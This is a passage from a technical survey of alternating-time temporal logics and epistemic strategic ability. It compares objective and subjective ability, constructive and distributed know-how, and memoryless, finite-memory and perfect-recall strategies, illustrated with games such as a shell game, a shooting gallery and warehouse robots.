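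In *Epistemic Skills Reasoning about Knowledge and Oblivion*, Liang and Wáng (2025) associate *de re* knowledge with "knowing how" and *de dicto* knowledge with "knowing that".

The two most common readings are the second, objective ability, and the fourth, subjective ability. Bulling and colleagues regard subjective ability as closest to the everyday meaning of "ability", especially for people, and objective ability as important for machines and programs. A designer who knows the code can install "type 0" in a machine that cannot work it out, whereas a robber with nobody to advise him needs subjective ability.

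Subjective ability is also connected to rational play. A strategy is undominated if, among the states the agent considers possible, no other strategy succeeds from all the states where the first one does and from at least one more. Jamroga and Ågotnes report that, in finite models, an agent knows how to achieve a goal exactly when it knows that playing any undominated strategy will achieve it. If some strategy works from every state the agent considers possible, any strategy that fails from one of them is dominated. At v0, "type 0" and "type 1" are both undominated and each fails from one state, so rational play does not guarantee that the robber opens the safe.

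### Counting outcomes from every possible state

Under the standard repair, which goes back to work by Schobbens in 2004, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is true at q if a has a uniform strategy such that γ is true on every path that can result from following it, starting from *any* state that a cannot distinguish from q. This makes ability subjective. At v0, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is now false, because "type 0" fails from v1 and "type 1" fails from v0.

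Under this definition the knowledge operator is redundant, since Bulling and colleagues show that

K_a φ is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(φ U φ).

Here φ is a formula about states. The formula φ U φ is true on a path exactly when φ is true at the path's first state. If φ is true there, the "until" condition is met immediately. If the condition is met only later, φ must be true at every earlier state, including the first. Agent a's actions cannot change a path's first state, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(φ U φ) is true when φ is true at the first state of every path considered. Those paths start from all the states a cannot distinguish from the actual one, so this is the truth condition for K_a φ. Under objective ability, the same formula would mean only that φ is true.

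The repair makes the weaker readings harder to express. If one strategy works from every state in a's cell, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is true throughout the cell, so K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ, and adding K_a no longer gives the *de dicto* reading. One earlier logic, ATOL, added a separate ability operator for each way a given set of agents might identify a strategy. Jamroga and Ågotnes call the result "rather baroque".

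### Constructive knowledge

Their own solution keeps a single ability operator and adds a second kind of knowledge operator, written 𝕂_a here. They call it constructive knowledge, after constructivism in mathematics, which accepts a proof that something exists only if the proof shows how to find or construct it. An agent knows constructively that a strategy exists only if it can produce one.

To make this work, they evaluate formulas at sets of states instead of single states. For a non-empty set Q:

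- an atomic proposition is true at Q if it is true at every state in Q;
- ¬φ is true at Q if φ is not true at Q;
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true at Q if A has *one* uniform strategy that guarantees γ from every state in Q;
- K_a φ is true at Q if φ is true *separately* at each state that a cannot distinguish from some state in Q;
- 𝕂_a φ is true at Q if φ is true at the *set* of all those states taken together.

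A formula is true at a single state q exactly when it is true at {q}. So at q, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ expresses objective ability, K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ *de dicto* knowledge, and 𝕂_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ *de re* knowledge. For the robber at v0, K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true because ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true at both {v0} and {v1}. But 𝕂_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is false because no single strategy opens the safe from both states in {v0, v1}.

The operators can also be nested. K_a 𝕂_b⟨⟨b⟩⟩F win means that a knows that b knows how to win. 𝕂_a 𝕂_b⟨⟨b⟩⟩F win means that a can identify a strategy that b knows to be winning. If the banker could type the code too, the robber would know that the banker knows how to open the safe, but he would not know what the banker would type.

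Constructive knowledge satisfies both introspection principles and closure under known implication, but not the principle that whatever is known is true. In the shell game, "left" is true at q2 and false at q2', so it is not true at the set {q2, q2'}. This makes ¬left true at that set, so 𝕂_g ¬left is true at q2, although the ball is on the left.

𝕂_a ¬φ is always equivalent to ¬𝕂_a φ, so the formula means only that the guesser lacks constructive knowledge of "left". Jamroga and Ågotnes propose excluding formulas that apply a constructive operator directly to a negation, or to a conjunction containing one. This doesn't reduce what the language can express, because the negation can always be moved outside the operator. In the restricted language, whatever is constructively known is true.

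Ordinary knowledge can also be defined here, since K_a φ is equivalent to 𝕂_a⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φ U φ), where ∅ is the empty group. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φ U φ) holds in a set of states when φ is true at the start of every path from the set, so φ is evaluated at each state separately.

### Who has to identify a group's strategy

For a group, "the states they consider possible" could mean three things, one for each kind of group knowledge. A definition of ability can require a joint strategy that each member knows will work (𝔼_A), that the members could identify by pooling their information (𝔻_A), or whose success is common knowledge among them (ℂ_A).

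Bulling and colleagues use the everyone-knows version as their default because it is the most common in the literature, but they call the choice "somewhat arbitrary".

The card game shows the difference if a and b now work together to make a win. Suppose a has the ace and b has the queen. They win if a keeps its card and b leaves the rules alone. Robot a knows this strategy works because its ace would also beat a king, and b knows it because a king in a's hand would also beat the queen. But no strategy is commonly known to work. As far as a knows, b might have the king, and if b did, it would consider it possible that a had the queen. If a had the queen, it would have to keep it when b had the ace, with b changing the rules, but swap it when b had the king. No uniform strategy does both, since a could not tell the two cases apart.

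Suppose a has the queen and b has the king. Robot a should swap to get the ace, but it does not know this because b might have the ace, so the everyone-knows version fails. Robot b knows that "keep an ace, swap a queen" will work and could tell a what to do. Jamroga and Ågotnes call such an agent the "boss" who points out the strategy.

The agents who identify a strategy need not take part in it. In another example, a company must choose between producing on its own and working as a subcontractor, and the right choice depends on market conditions it cannot recognise. One consultant can recognise only a market dominated by a few large firms, and another can recognise only a bad economy. When the market favours small companies, neither consultant alone can recommend a plan that is sure to succeed, but together they can, because each can rule out the condition that the other cannot.

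The appropriate kind of group knowledge depends on whether the agents can talk. Herzig and Troquard argue for distributed knowledge because members of a coalition can share what they know before they act. A blind agent who can reach a switch and a lame agent who can see the lamp can then turn on the light together. Sharing knowledge doesn't help two blind agents who each have a switch if the light is on only when the switches are in the same position. Yet ATEL implies that these agents have common knowledge that they have a joint strategy.

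Agents who cannot talk may need common knowledge that a strategy wins, and even that may not be enough. If two people succeed by pressing the same button, it can be common knowledge that they would succeed by both pressing left or both pressing right, but they still have to choose the same one.

### The same state after different histories

All these definitions can use histories instead of states, and then what an agent knows how to do depends on how it reached its current state. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall*, illustrate this with a system they call T1. It has six states, w0, w1, w2, w0', w1' and w2', and one agent, a, who gives the instruction 0 or 1 at each step. The agent cannot distinguish a state from its primed counterpart. The atomic proposition p is true only at w2.

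H_a p means that agent a knows how to make p true at the next step. The agent remembers the instructions it gave and what it observed. Instruction 1 leads to w1 from both w0 and w0'. To reach w2, the agent must give instruction 0 from w1 and instruction 1 from w1'.

| History | The only other history a considers possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | w1' | H_a p is false, because the two states need different instructions |
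| w0, 1, w1 | w0', 1, w1 | H_a p is true, because instruction 0 works after both |
| w1, 0, w2 | w1', 0, w2' | p is true but K_a p is false |
| w0, 1, w1, 0, w2 | w0', 1, w1, 0, w2 | K_a p is true |

The first two histories both end in state w1, but the agent knows how to reach w2 after the second and not after the first. In the second history, the agent never learns whether it started at w0 or w0', but it knows it is in w1 because instruction 1 leads there from both.

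At w0, the agent knows how to reach a state in which it will know how to make p true, so H_a H_a p is true. But H_a p is false at w0, because H_a covers only one step and p is two steps away.

Naumov and Tao assume that the members of a group C pool their information, as in distributed knowledge. Each member remembers its own actions and what it observed, but does not see what anyone else did. H_C φ is true after a history h if the members of C can choose actions, one each, that make φ true at the next step after every history C cannot distinguish from h, whatever everyone else does. This is *de re* knowledge, since the same actions have to work after all those histories.

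### The axioms for know-how

Naumov and Tao's system contains the S5 principles for distributed knowledge, which they write K_C, along with the principle that a larger group knows whatever a smaller group within it knows. Five more axioms concern know-how:

| Axiom | Formula |
|---|---|
| Strategic introspection | H_C φ → K_C H_C φ |
| Cooperation | H_C(φ → ψ) → (H_D φ → H_{C∪D} ψ), if C and D have no members in common |
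| Empty coalition | K_∅ φ → H_∅ φ |
| Unachievability of falsehood | ¬H_C ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction |
| Perfect recall | H_D φ → H_D K_C φ, if D is a subset of C and C is not empty |

Strategic introspection holds because actions that work after every history C considers possible would work just as well if any of those histories were the actual one. Cooperation requires that C and D share no members, because the two groups act together and someone in both might have to do two things at once. With the usual rules of inference, the axioms yield every formula valid in all systems where each combination of actions leads to at least one next state.

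The perfect recall axiom means that if D knows how to make φ true, D also knows how to ensure that C knows φ is true. To prove it, suppose H_D φ is true after a history h, and let s be the actions D can use to make φ true. Suppose D carries out s after some history h₁ that it cannot distinguish from h. We must show that C then knows φ.

Any history that C cannot distinguish from the one that has just resulted is equally long, because C has at least one member and members can count steps. It therefore consists of an earlier history h₂ followed by one more step. The members of C remember what they observed and did, so C cannot distinguish h₂ from h₁, and its members acted the same way in the step after each. Every member of D belongs to C, so D cannot distinguish h₂ from h₁ either, and it carried out s after both. Since D could not distinguish h₁ from h, it cannot distinguish h₂ from h. By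 assumption, s makes φ true after every history that D cannot distinguish from h, so φ is true after the step that follows h₂.

Each condition on the axiom is necessary:

- **D must be a subset of C.** Otherwise a member of D could make φ true by an action that nobody in C notices.
- **C must not be empty.** A group with no members cannot distinguish any two histories, even of different lengths, so K_∅ φ means that φ is true after every history. If p is false only at a starting state to which play never returns, H_∅ p is true everywhere, since p will be true at the next step whatever happens. But K_∅ p is always false.

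However, D may be empty. If φ will be true at the next step whatever anyone does, any nonempty group will know it then.

The proof uses memory of both observations and actions, and the axiom can fail if either kind of memory is missing. Two examples from the previous section show this. The axiom fails for the guesser without memory after q0 q1 when φ is "left". It also fails in the one-player game where the player forgets having chosen α, if p is true only at q2.

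### Plans of more than one step

Naumov and Tao's operator covers only one step. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) defines know-how for a single agent whose plan can have any number of steps. Kh φ means that the agent has a uniform strategy that always finishes after finitely many steps, and only in cells where φ is true throughout. The agent must be able to carry out the action the strategy prescribes for a cell at every state in that cell.

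In one example, a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but does not know whether the patient has an allergy. Pills are sure to work if the patient doesn't have the allergy, but may fail otherwise. Surgery is sure to work if the patient has the allergy, and is not an option otherwise. If the doctor can test for the allergy, she knows how to cure the pain, because she can choose the treatment based on the result. If no test is available, she knows only that some treatment would work.

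Allowing longer plans changes the axioms. Kφ → Kh φ holds, because an agent that already knows φ can achieve it by doing nothing. Kh Kh φ → Kh φ also holds, because the agent can follow one plan until it knows how to continue and then follow another. The corresponding principle for H_a fails at w0 in T1, where H_a H_a p is true and H_a p is false. Fervari and colleagues point out that Kh Kh φ → Kh φ suits goal-directed know-how better than know-how as a skill. Someone who knows how to sign up for an excellent swimming course may know how to become able to swim, but cannot swim yet.

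Their logic also contains Kh φ → Kh Kφ, which resembles the perfect recall axiom but follows from their definition of success, without any assumption about memory. A plan must end in a cell where φ is true throughout, so that the agent knows φ. In the one-player game, their definition therefore implies that the player does *not* know how to make p true, because α leads to a state that the player cannot distinguish from one where p is false. Fervari and colleagues consider the principle reasonable for agents who never forget but less so for others, because someone may know how to get drunk without knowing how to come to know that they are drunk.

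*Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang 2025) combines longer plans with groups. A group can use its members' actions, combinations of them, and actions that no smaller group could perform, such as two people carrying a heavy couch around a corner. In one example, two doctors treat a patient with two conditions. Each doctor knows that the patient has one of the conditions but is unsure about the other, and has no single treatment that would work whether or not the patient has the other condition. Once they pool their information, they know that the patient has both, and they can cure both by each giving a treatment. People outside the group cannot affect the results of its actions, whereas in Naumov and Tao's logic they can.

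The cooperation axiom fails in this setting. Suppose a door is shut and everyone knows it. One group knows how to have the door shut, by doing nothing, and another knows how to have it open. "The door is shut" is equivalent to "if the door is open, then ⊥", so the axiom would imply that the two groups together know how to make a contradiction true. With Naumov and Tao's one-step operator, the groups could not both know how to get their outcomes, because the door cannot be both open and shut at the next step.

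*The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is Δ₂ᵖ-Complete* (2026) concerns checking whether a formula of Liu and Wang's logic is true in a given model. It shows that this problem is among the hardest that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to problems in NP. It is still not known how hard it is to decide whether a formula of that logic is true in at least one model. *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) settles this question for a simpler kind of know-how, in which a plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Under that definition, the doctor with the allergy test does not know how to cure the pain, because what she should do after the test depends on the result.

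## What agents with and without memory can achieve

Each definition of ability in the previous section can use memoryless or history-based strategies. Whether the choice matters depends on what the agents can see and on the form of their goal.

### Four kinds of strategy

*Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall* (Schobbens, 2004) studied a version of ATL in which each agent has a given memory. Schobbens's classification of strategies, now the standard one, rests on two distinctions. Catta, Ferrando and Malvone (2025) phrase them as questions to settle before verifying a system: can each agent distinguish any two ways the system might evolve, and do agents need to remember the past to choose actions that achieve their goal?

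| | Perfect recall | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | IR: any function from histories to actions | Ir: any function from states to actions |
| Imperfect information | iR: a uniform function from histories to actions | ir: a uniform function from states to actions |

The letters i and r stand for information and recall, and a capital means that the information or recall is perfect. Authors often attach the letters to a logic's name, so ATL_ir is ATL with uniform memoryless strategies.

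Most logics build one of the four cases into the definition of the ability operator. In *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, Knight and Maubert (2019) instead leave strategies unrestricted and let formulas impose the restrictions. Formulas in their language can refer to an agent's actions and compare the different outcomes of a strategy, so they can require a strategy to be uniform, memoryless or both.

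A memoryless strategy is a special case of a strategy on histories. Agents with perfect recall can therefore achieve any goal that memoryless agents can, at least if the goal itself includes no claims about abilities.

### A single goal under perfect information

For the formulas of ATL, where each ability operator governs a single temporal operator, memory adds nothing under perfect information. To see why, suppose that group A wants to reach a state where p is true, in a game with finitely many states. One can find the states from which A can do this in stages:

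1. Start with the states where p is true.
2. Add every state at which A has a joint move that leads into the set built so far, whatever the others do.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

From any state in the final set W, A can play the move that justified adding that state. Each such move leads to a state added at an earlier stage, so A reaches p after finitely many steps. The move depends only on the current state, so this strategy is memoryless.

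Even a strategy with memory fails from a state outside W. Whatever joint move A makes there, the others have a reply that keeps play outside W, since otherwise the second step would have added the state to W. The others can keep doing this forever, and p is false everywhere outside W, so p never becomes true.

In the shell game with transparent shells, the first stage contains only q3, where the guesser has won. The second adds q2 and q2', the third adds q1 and q1', and the fourth adds q0. The resulting strategy is to pick the left shell at q2 and the right shell at q2'.

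This is called a fixed-point argument because W is the smallest set of states that satisfies the equivalence

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p ↔ p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p.

The other temporal operators need only small changes. For G p, one starts with all the states where p is true and repeatedly removes those from which A cannot guarantee staying in the set. For q U p, the second step adds only states where q is true. X p concerns a single move. If the goal contains another ability operator, one first finds the states where the inner formula is true and then treats that formula as a new atom. Bulling and Jamroga (2014), in *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability*, call the result folklore and extend it to games with infinitely many states.

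The argument relies on opponents who can vary their replies. Suppose two players repeatedly pick left or right at the same time, and the first player wins as soon as the picks match. If the opponent must always make the same pick, a first player with memory can win by trying left and then, if that fails, right. A memoryless first player also makes the same pick every time, so they never win if the opponent's fixed pick is the other one.

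*Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (2026) reports a similar effect for teams whose members can randomise. If a team can guarantee reaching its target with probability above some threshold against every opponent, it can do so with a memoryless strategy. But in some games, a team facing a memoryless opponent does strictly better if it uses memory.

### Two goals for one robot

Even under perfect information, memory matters when one strategy has to achieve two goals. In an example from Bulling and Jamroga, a robot at its base can clean a room or deliver a package, and it returns to base after either task. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F clean ∧ F delivered) means the robot has a strategy that completes both tasks.

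A memoryless robot always makes the same choice at its base, so it either cleans forever or delivers forever. A robot with memory can clean first and deliver second. The formula belongs to ATL⁺, a modest extension of ATL that can combine single temporal goals using "and", "or" and "not". It falls outside ATL because two temporal operators share one ability operator.

A similar formula that does belong to ATL, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F(clean ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F delivered), is true for both robots. The inner ability operator requires *some* strategy that leads to a delivery once the room is clean, and the memoryless robot has one. It would have to switch to that strategy after cleaning the room, which the formula permits.

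With perfect recall and perfect information, the robot can combine the two strategies into one, so the following equivalence is valid:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F p ∧ F q) ↔ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F((p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F q) ∨ (q ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p)).

For memoryless agents, only the implication from left to right is valid.

### Remembering what one saw

Under imperfect information, memory can matter even for a single goal. In the original shell game, a memoryless guesser must pick the same shell at q2 and q2'. If the guesser always picks left, the shuffler can put the ball on the right, and vice versa. So ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is false at q0 for memoryless strategies.

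A guesser with perfect recall can pick left after q0 q1 q2 and right after q0 q1' q2'. This strategy always wins, so ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is true at q0, as Bulling and colleagues show.

The fixed-point argument fails here because it relies on choosing a move for each state separately, and no uniform memoryless strategy includes both the move chosen at q2 and the one chosen at q2'.

The guesser only has to remember information the game provides, but agents may also have to act to get information and then remember it. Bulling and Jamroga describe two robots on opposite sides of a carriage, which moves along a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 0. If only robot 2 pushes, it moves the other way. If both push or both wait, it does not move. Robot 1 cannot tell position 0 from position 2, and robot 2 cannot tell position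 0 from position 1.

The carriage starts at position 0, and the robots' goal, F G pos1, is to bring it to position 1 and keep it there. A memoryless joint strategy achieves this, although Bulling and Jamroga state that none does. Robot 2 always waits, and robot 1 pushes except when the carriage is at position 1, which it can recognise.

The statement becomes true if *neither* robot can tell position 0 from position 1. Memoryless robots must then perform the same joint action at both positions. If that action moves the carriage, the carriage cannot stay at position 1. If it doesn't, the carriage never leaves position 0.

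Robots with perfect recall succeed in this version too. Robot 1 pushes and robot 2 waits until they see that the carriage is at position 2, which takes at most two steps. Robot 2 then pushes once to move it back to position 1, and from then on both wait. The same plan works if the carriage starts at position 1, so the robots know in advance that it will succeed.

Only robot 1 needs memory. Robot 2 can follow the memoryless rule "push at position 2 and otherwise wait", but robot 1 must push at positions 0 and 1 before it has seen position 2 and wait at 0 and 1 afterwards.

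### Combining an opening move with a later strategy

Planners often break a long task into a good first move and a plan for what comes next. The corresponding principle, which one might call the composition principle, is

⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p.

Under perfect information, if an agent can ensure that at the next step it will be able to achieve p, then it can already achieve p. This principle is valid because it is part of the fixed-point equivalence. For subjective ability under imperfect information, it is valid for agents with perfect recall but not for memoryless agents.

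Bulling and Jamroga show this with a shooting gallery. A rubber duck is in one of two closed cells, and the shooter does not know which. At each turn the shooter can shoot left, shoot right or look. A shot ends the game. Looking opens the cells for one step and shows where the duck is. The cells then close and look the same as before.

Once the cells are open, the shooter knows how to hit the duck, even with a memoryless strategy. The strategy "shoot left whenever the cells are closed" works if the duck is on the left, and "shoot right whenever the cells are closed" works if it is on the right. At the start, then, the shooter can ensure by looking that at the next step he will know how to hit the duck, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot is true.

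The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot is false at the start for a memoryless shooter, who must do the same thing every time the cells are closed. If he shoots left or right, he may miss, and if he looks, he will keep looking forever. A shooter with memory looks once and then shoots at the cell where he saw the duck.

The general proof for agents with perfect recall follows the same pattern. Suppose agent a has a first move after which it will know how to achieve p. Then for each cell of indistinguishable states it might reach, a single strategy achieves p from every state in the cell. Agent a can make the first move, observe which cell it is in, and follow the strategy for that cell. The combined strategy is uniform because a remembers which cell it observed.

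With *objective* ability, the principle fails even for agents with perfect recall. In an earlier paper with the same title, Jamroga and Bulling add a second agent who puts the duck in a cell out of the shooter's sight, and they remove the option of looking. Wherever the duck ends up, some uniform strategy hits it, so the shooter will have the objective ability to hit it. But before the second agent acts, no single strategy guarantees a hit, and memory doesn't help because the shooter never sees anything that distinguishes the two histories. The same is true of the robber waiting for the banker to set the code.

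### Which principles hold for which agents

Bulling and Jamroga use formulas like these to compare the different kinds of ability. They ask which formulas are valid, meaning true at every state of every game, for each kind. Besides the composition principle, two more are useful:

- **Decomposition:** ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p → p ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p. If a can achieve p, then either p is already true or a can ensure that it will still be able to achieve p at the next step.
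- **Joint control:** ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F ¬p → ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩G p, where Agt is the group of all agents. The empty group can guarantee only what happens on every path, so the left-hand side means that p stays true forever on at least one path. The principle is that all the agents together can then keep p true.

| Kind of ability | Composition | Decomposition | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, with or without memory | Valid | Valid | Valid |
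| Subjective, perfect recall | Valid | Not valid | Not valid |
| Subjective, memoryless | Not valid | Not valid | Not valid |
| Objective, perfect recall | Not valid | Valid | Valid |
| Objective, memoryless | Not valid | Valid | Not valid |

Objective ability with perfect recall differs from objective ability without memory when all the agents act together. In Bulling and Jamroga's example, an absent-minded husband should kiss his wife exactly once in the morning. She gets angry if he doesn't kiss her and suspicious if he kisses her twice. The situations before and after the first kiss look the same to him. A good outcome is possible, but a memoryless husband cannot bring it about, because he must kiss her either both times or neither time. With perfect recall, the agents can together follow any path they choose, since each strategy can prescribe a separate action for each step.

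Decomposition fails for subjective ability even with perfect recall. A shooter who sees the duck in an open cell knows how to hit it, but under the standard definition he no longer knows how once the cell closes, because the inner ability operator is evaluated without his earlier observations. The next section examines this feature.

No two rows of the table are the same, so the five kinds of ability give five different versions of ATL. Bulling and Jamroga prove that any ATL formula valid for memoryless agents is also valid for agents with perfect recall, and that any formula valid under imperfect information is also valid under perfect information. But subjective and objective ability each have valid formulas that the other lacks.

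In the richer language ATL\*, the first row splits in two, because the cleaning robot example distinguishes agents with memory from agents without it. Some formulas are then valid under perfect information without memory but not under imperfect information with perfect recall, and vice versa, so neither perfect information nor perfect recall makes up for the lack of the other.

### More valid formulas does not mean more ability

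Bulling and Jamroga warn against concluding that agents can do more because more formulas are valid for them. A formula of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is valid only if every possible path satisfies γ, since for any other goal one can construct a game in which A cannot achieve it. Similarly, ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is valid only if no path could satisfy γ. The interesting valid formulas connect one ability to another, as the composition principle does.

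Such a formula can fail when agents can achieve more. Objective ability is easier to have than subjective ability. While the second agent is about to hide the duck, switching from subjective to objective ability makes ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot true but leaves ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot false. The composition principle, by which the first formula implies the second, therefore fails for objective ability. It held for subjective ability only because ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot was false.

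A larger set of valid formulas indicates a narrower class of games. Playing with perfect recall amounts to playing without memory in a game whose states record everything that has happened. Any formula that is true for memoryless play in every game is therefore true in these games too, but a formula that is true in all of them can fail in others.

### Turning histories into states

One can unfold a game into a tree whose states are the histories of the original game. Each history has the same atomic propositions and available actions as its last state, and each step of play extends the history by one state. An agent cannot distinguish two states of the tree if it cannot distinguish the corresponding histories in the original game. A memoryless strategy in the tree assigns an action to each history, so it is the same as a strategy with perfect recall in the original game.

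The tree for the shell game starts with q0. It has two states after one step, q0 q1 and q0 q1', and two after the next, q0 q1 q2 and q0 q1' q2'. Each of the last two leads to a win or a loss, so there are four states after three steps and at every step after that. The guesser can tell all of these states apart. Unfolding therefore turns the guesser's imperfect information into perfect information, so the fixed-point argument applies again and a memoryless strategy is enough.

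Bulling and Jamroga prove that, for perfect information and for objective ability, an ATL\* formula is true at a state of the original game with perfect recall if and only if it is true at the root of the tree. In the tree, it makes no difference whether agents have memory. Subjective ability is harder to handle because a nested ability operator makes agents start again from what they can currently see. In the original game, a guesser who starts afresh at q2 considers q2' possible, but in the tree the guesser at q0 q1 q2 does not consider q0 q1' q2' possible. Bulling and Jamroga therefore add further trees to represent what agents would consider possible if they started afresh, and link these to the first tree through the indistinguishability relations. They call the result a "pando", after a colony of aspens.

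Unfolding is mainly a tool for proofs, since the tree is infinite whenever play can go on forever. If the agents need to remember only a few things, a modeller can add those to the states directly. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* notes that this would work for its case study, a security protocol that checks how far away a device is. The modeller then has to work out what the agents should remember, whereas an algorithm that finds strategies with memory can use the model unchanged.

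### How much memory is enough

A task often requires far less memory than perfect recall provides. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester 2013) studies strategies that use an amount of memory between none and perfect recall. It models an agent's strategy as a machine with a finite number of memory states. At each step, the current memory state and the agent's observation determine the action and the next memory state. A strategy with k memory states is a k-memory strategy, so a memoryless strategy is a 1-memory strategy.

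Two memory states are enough for the cleaning robot, which has to record whether it has already cleaned, and for the guesser, who has to record whether the ball went into the right-hand shell. The shooter in the gallery needs three, because the closed cells always look the same and he must be able to respond to them in three ways, by looking, shooting left or shooting right. A robot that must do n different tasks needs n memory states if it returns to base after each task and sees nothing there that shows what it has done. Its memory state alone determines which task it does next, so with k states it can choose at most k different tasks. Having n states is enough, because it can use one for each task.

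Some authors limit memory differently, letting agents remember only their last m observations, which can be a much stronger restriction. Suppose the shuffler can keep the shells closed for as long as he likes before letting the guesser pick. He can then wait until a guesser who remembers only the last m observations has forgotten where the ball went, however large m is. A guesser with two memory states never forgets, because she chooses what to store.

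*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also defines bounded memory by finite-state machines, but notes that strategic logics more often define it by a fixed number of past observations. It focuses on bounded-memory strategies because memoryless strategies are a special case of them.

Vester shows that both k-memory ability and ability with any finite amount of memory differ from memoryless ability and from ability with perfect recall. Under perfect information, though, if agents in a finite game can achieve a goal expressible in ATL\* with perfect recall, they can also achieve it with some finite amount of memory.

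In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, Najib (2026) describes two warehouse robots that carry pallets from two loading bays. A delivery requires both robots to choose the same bay. Other traffic may block the aisle, but after any failed attempt, the aisle is always clear for the next one. The robots must serve both bays infinitely often.

No memoryless joint strategy guarantees that both bays get served. If the robots' fixed choices for an ordinary attempt agree, the traffic can leave the aisle clear every time, so the robots serve only the bay they chose. If those choices disagree, every ordinary attempt fails, and the robots' fixed choices for the attempt that follows let them serve at most one bay. Two memory states are enough, because the robots can record which bay they served last and go to the other one.

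Najib's logic can also require a minimum average payoff in the long run. In the example, a delivery earns 4 points for its bay's production line, and both lines lose 1 point for each failed attempt. If the traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, robots that alternate between the bays earn each line 2 points every six steps, an average of 1/3 per step. No strategy can guarantee both lines more than that.

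With goals of this kind, finite memory is no longer always enough, even under perfect information. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it spends at its base and nothing for a step at a distant site, which it must visit infinitely often. With perfect recall, it can make its visits rarer and rarer, for example at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so that its average approaches 1. With k memory states, it can stay at its base for at most k steps in a row, because if it stayed longer it would repeat a memory state there and never leave. Its average is therefore at most k/(k + 1).

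The robot can get arbitrarily close to an average of 1 by adding memory states, but it can't reach 1. Najib proves more generally that when the payoff requirement concerns a single quantity, finite memory can achieve every average strictly below the best that perfect recall can guarantee. The memory required can grow in proportion to the denominator of the target. This robot needs 99 memory states for an average of 99/100 and 999 for an average of 999/1000.

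Analysing agents with bounded memory can also help to settle what agents with perfect recall can do. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone evaluate formulas for agents with bounded recall using three truth values: true, false and undefined. A result of true or false is also correct for perfect recall, but an undefined result leaves the question open. No method can answer every question, because the general problem is undecidable for teams with imperfect information and perfect recall.

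## Whether agents keep their memories when a new goal begins

In ATL\*, an agent's goal can concern an ability. For example, a robot footballer a might have the task ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F(b has the ball ∧ ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F goal), which means getting the ball to its teammate b at a moment when b is able to score. Bulling and colleagues, who give this example, ask whether b, when trying to score, can use what it saw before the pass. Under the standard semantics for subjective ability, b cannot do so, even if it has perfect recall.

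### An ability that seems to disappear

At the start of the shell game, a guesser with perfect recall can guarantee a win, so ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is true at q0. Suppose the shuffler puts the ball on the left and closes the shells, which brings play to q2. Under the standard semantics, ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is false there, because no single strategy wins from both q2 and q2'. Since the shuffler can always bring play to q2, this formula is true at q0:

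⟨⟨s⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win

So at q0 the guesser can guarantee a win, but the shuffler can force the game to a point where the guesser can no longer guarantee one.

The two claims are consistent only because they describe the guesser's information differently. The strategy for the outer goal can use everything the guesser has seen since q0. When the inner formula is evaluated at q2, the guesser chooses a new strategy that can depend only on the history from q2 onward. The guesser has perfect recall while pursuing each goal but forgets all earlier observations when a new goal begins. In *ATL∗ With Truly Perfect Recall*, Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici compare this to first-order logic, where a nested quantifier can give a variable a new value regardless of its old one.

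### The two semantics side by side

The alternative, which Bulling and colleagues call "truly perfect recall", is to keep the whole path and mark the current position on it. In the table, λ is a path and λ[i] is its state at position i, counting from 0. The current state is λ[0] in the standard semantics and λ[k] in the history-based semantics, where k is the marked position and the states before it are the past.

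| Formula | Standard: true on λ if | History-based: true at position k of λ if |
|---|---|---|
| p | p is true at λ[0] | p is true at λ[k] |
| ¬φ | φ is not true on λ | φ is not true at position k |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true on λ | φ and ψ are both true at position k |
| X φ | φ is true on λ without its first state | φ is true at position k + 1 |
| φ U ψ | For some i ≥ 0, ψ is true on λ without its first i states, and φ is true on λ without its first j states for every j < i | For some i ≥ k, ψ is true at position i, and φ is true at every position from k to i − 1 |
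| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ | A has a uniform joint strategy that makes γ true on every path it allows from any state that some member cannot distinguish from λ[0] | A has a uniform joint strategy that makes γ true at position k of every path it allows after any history that some member cannot distinguish from λ[0] … λ[k] |

In the standard semantics, the clauses for X and U remove the states already visited, so the ability clause depends only on the current state.

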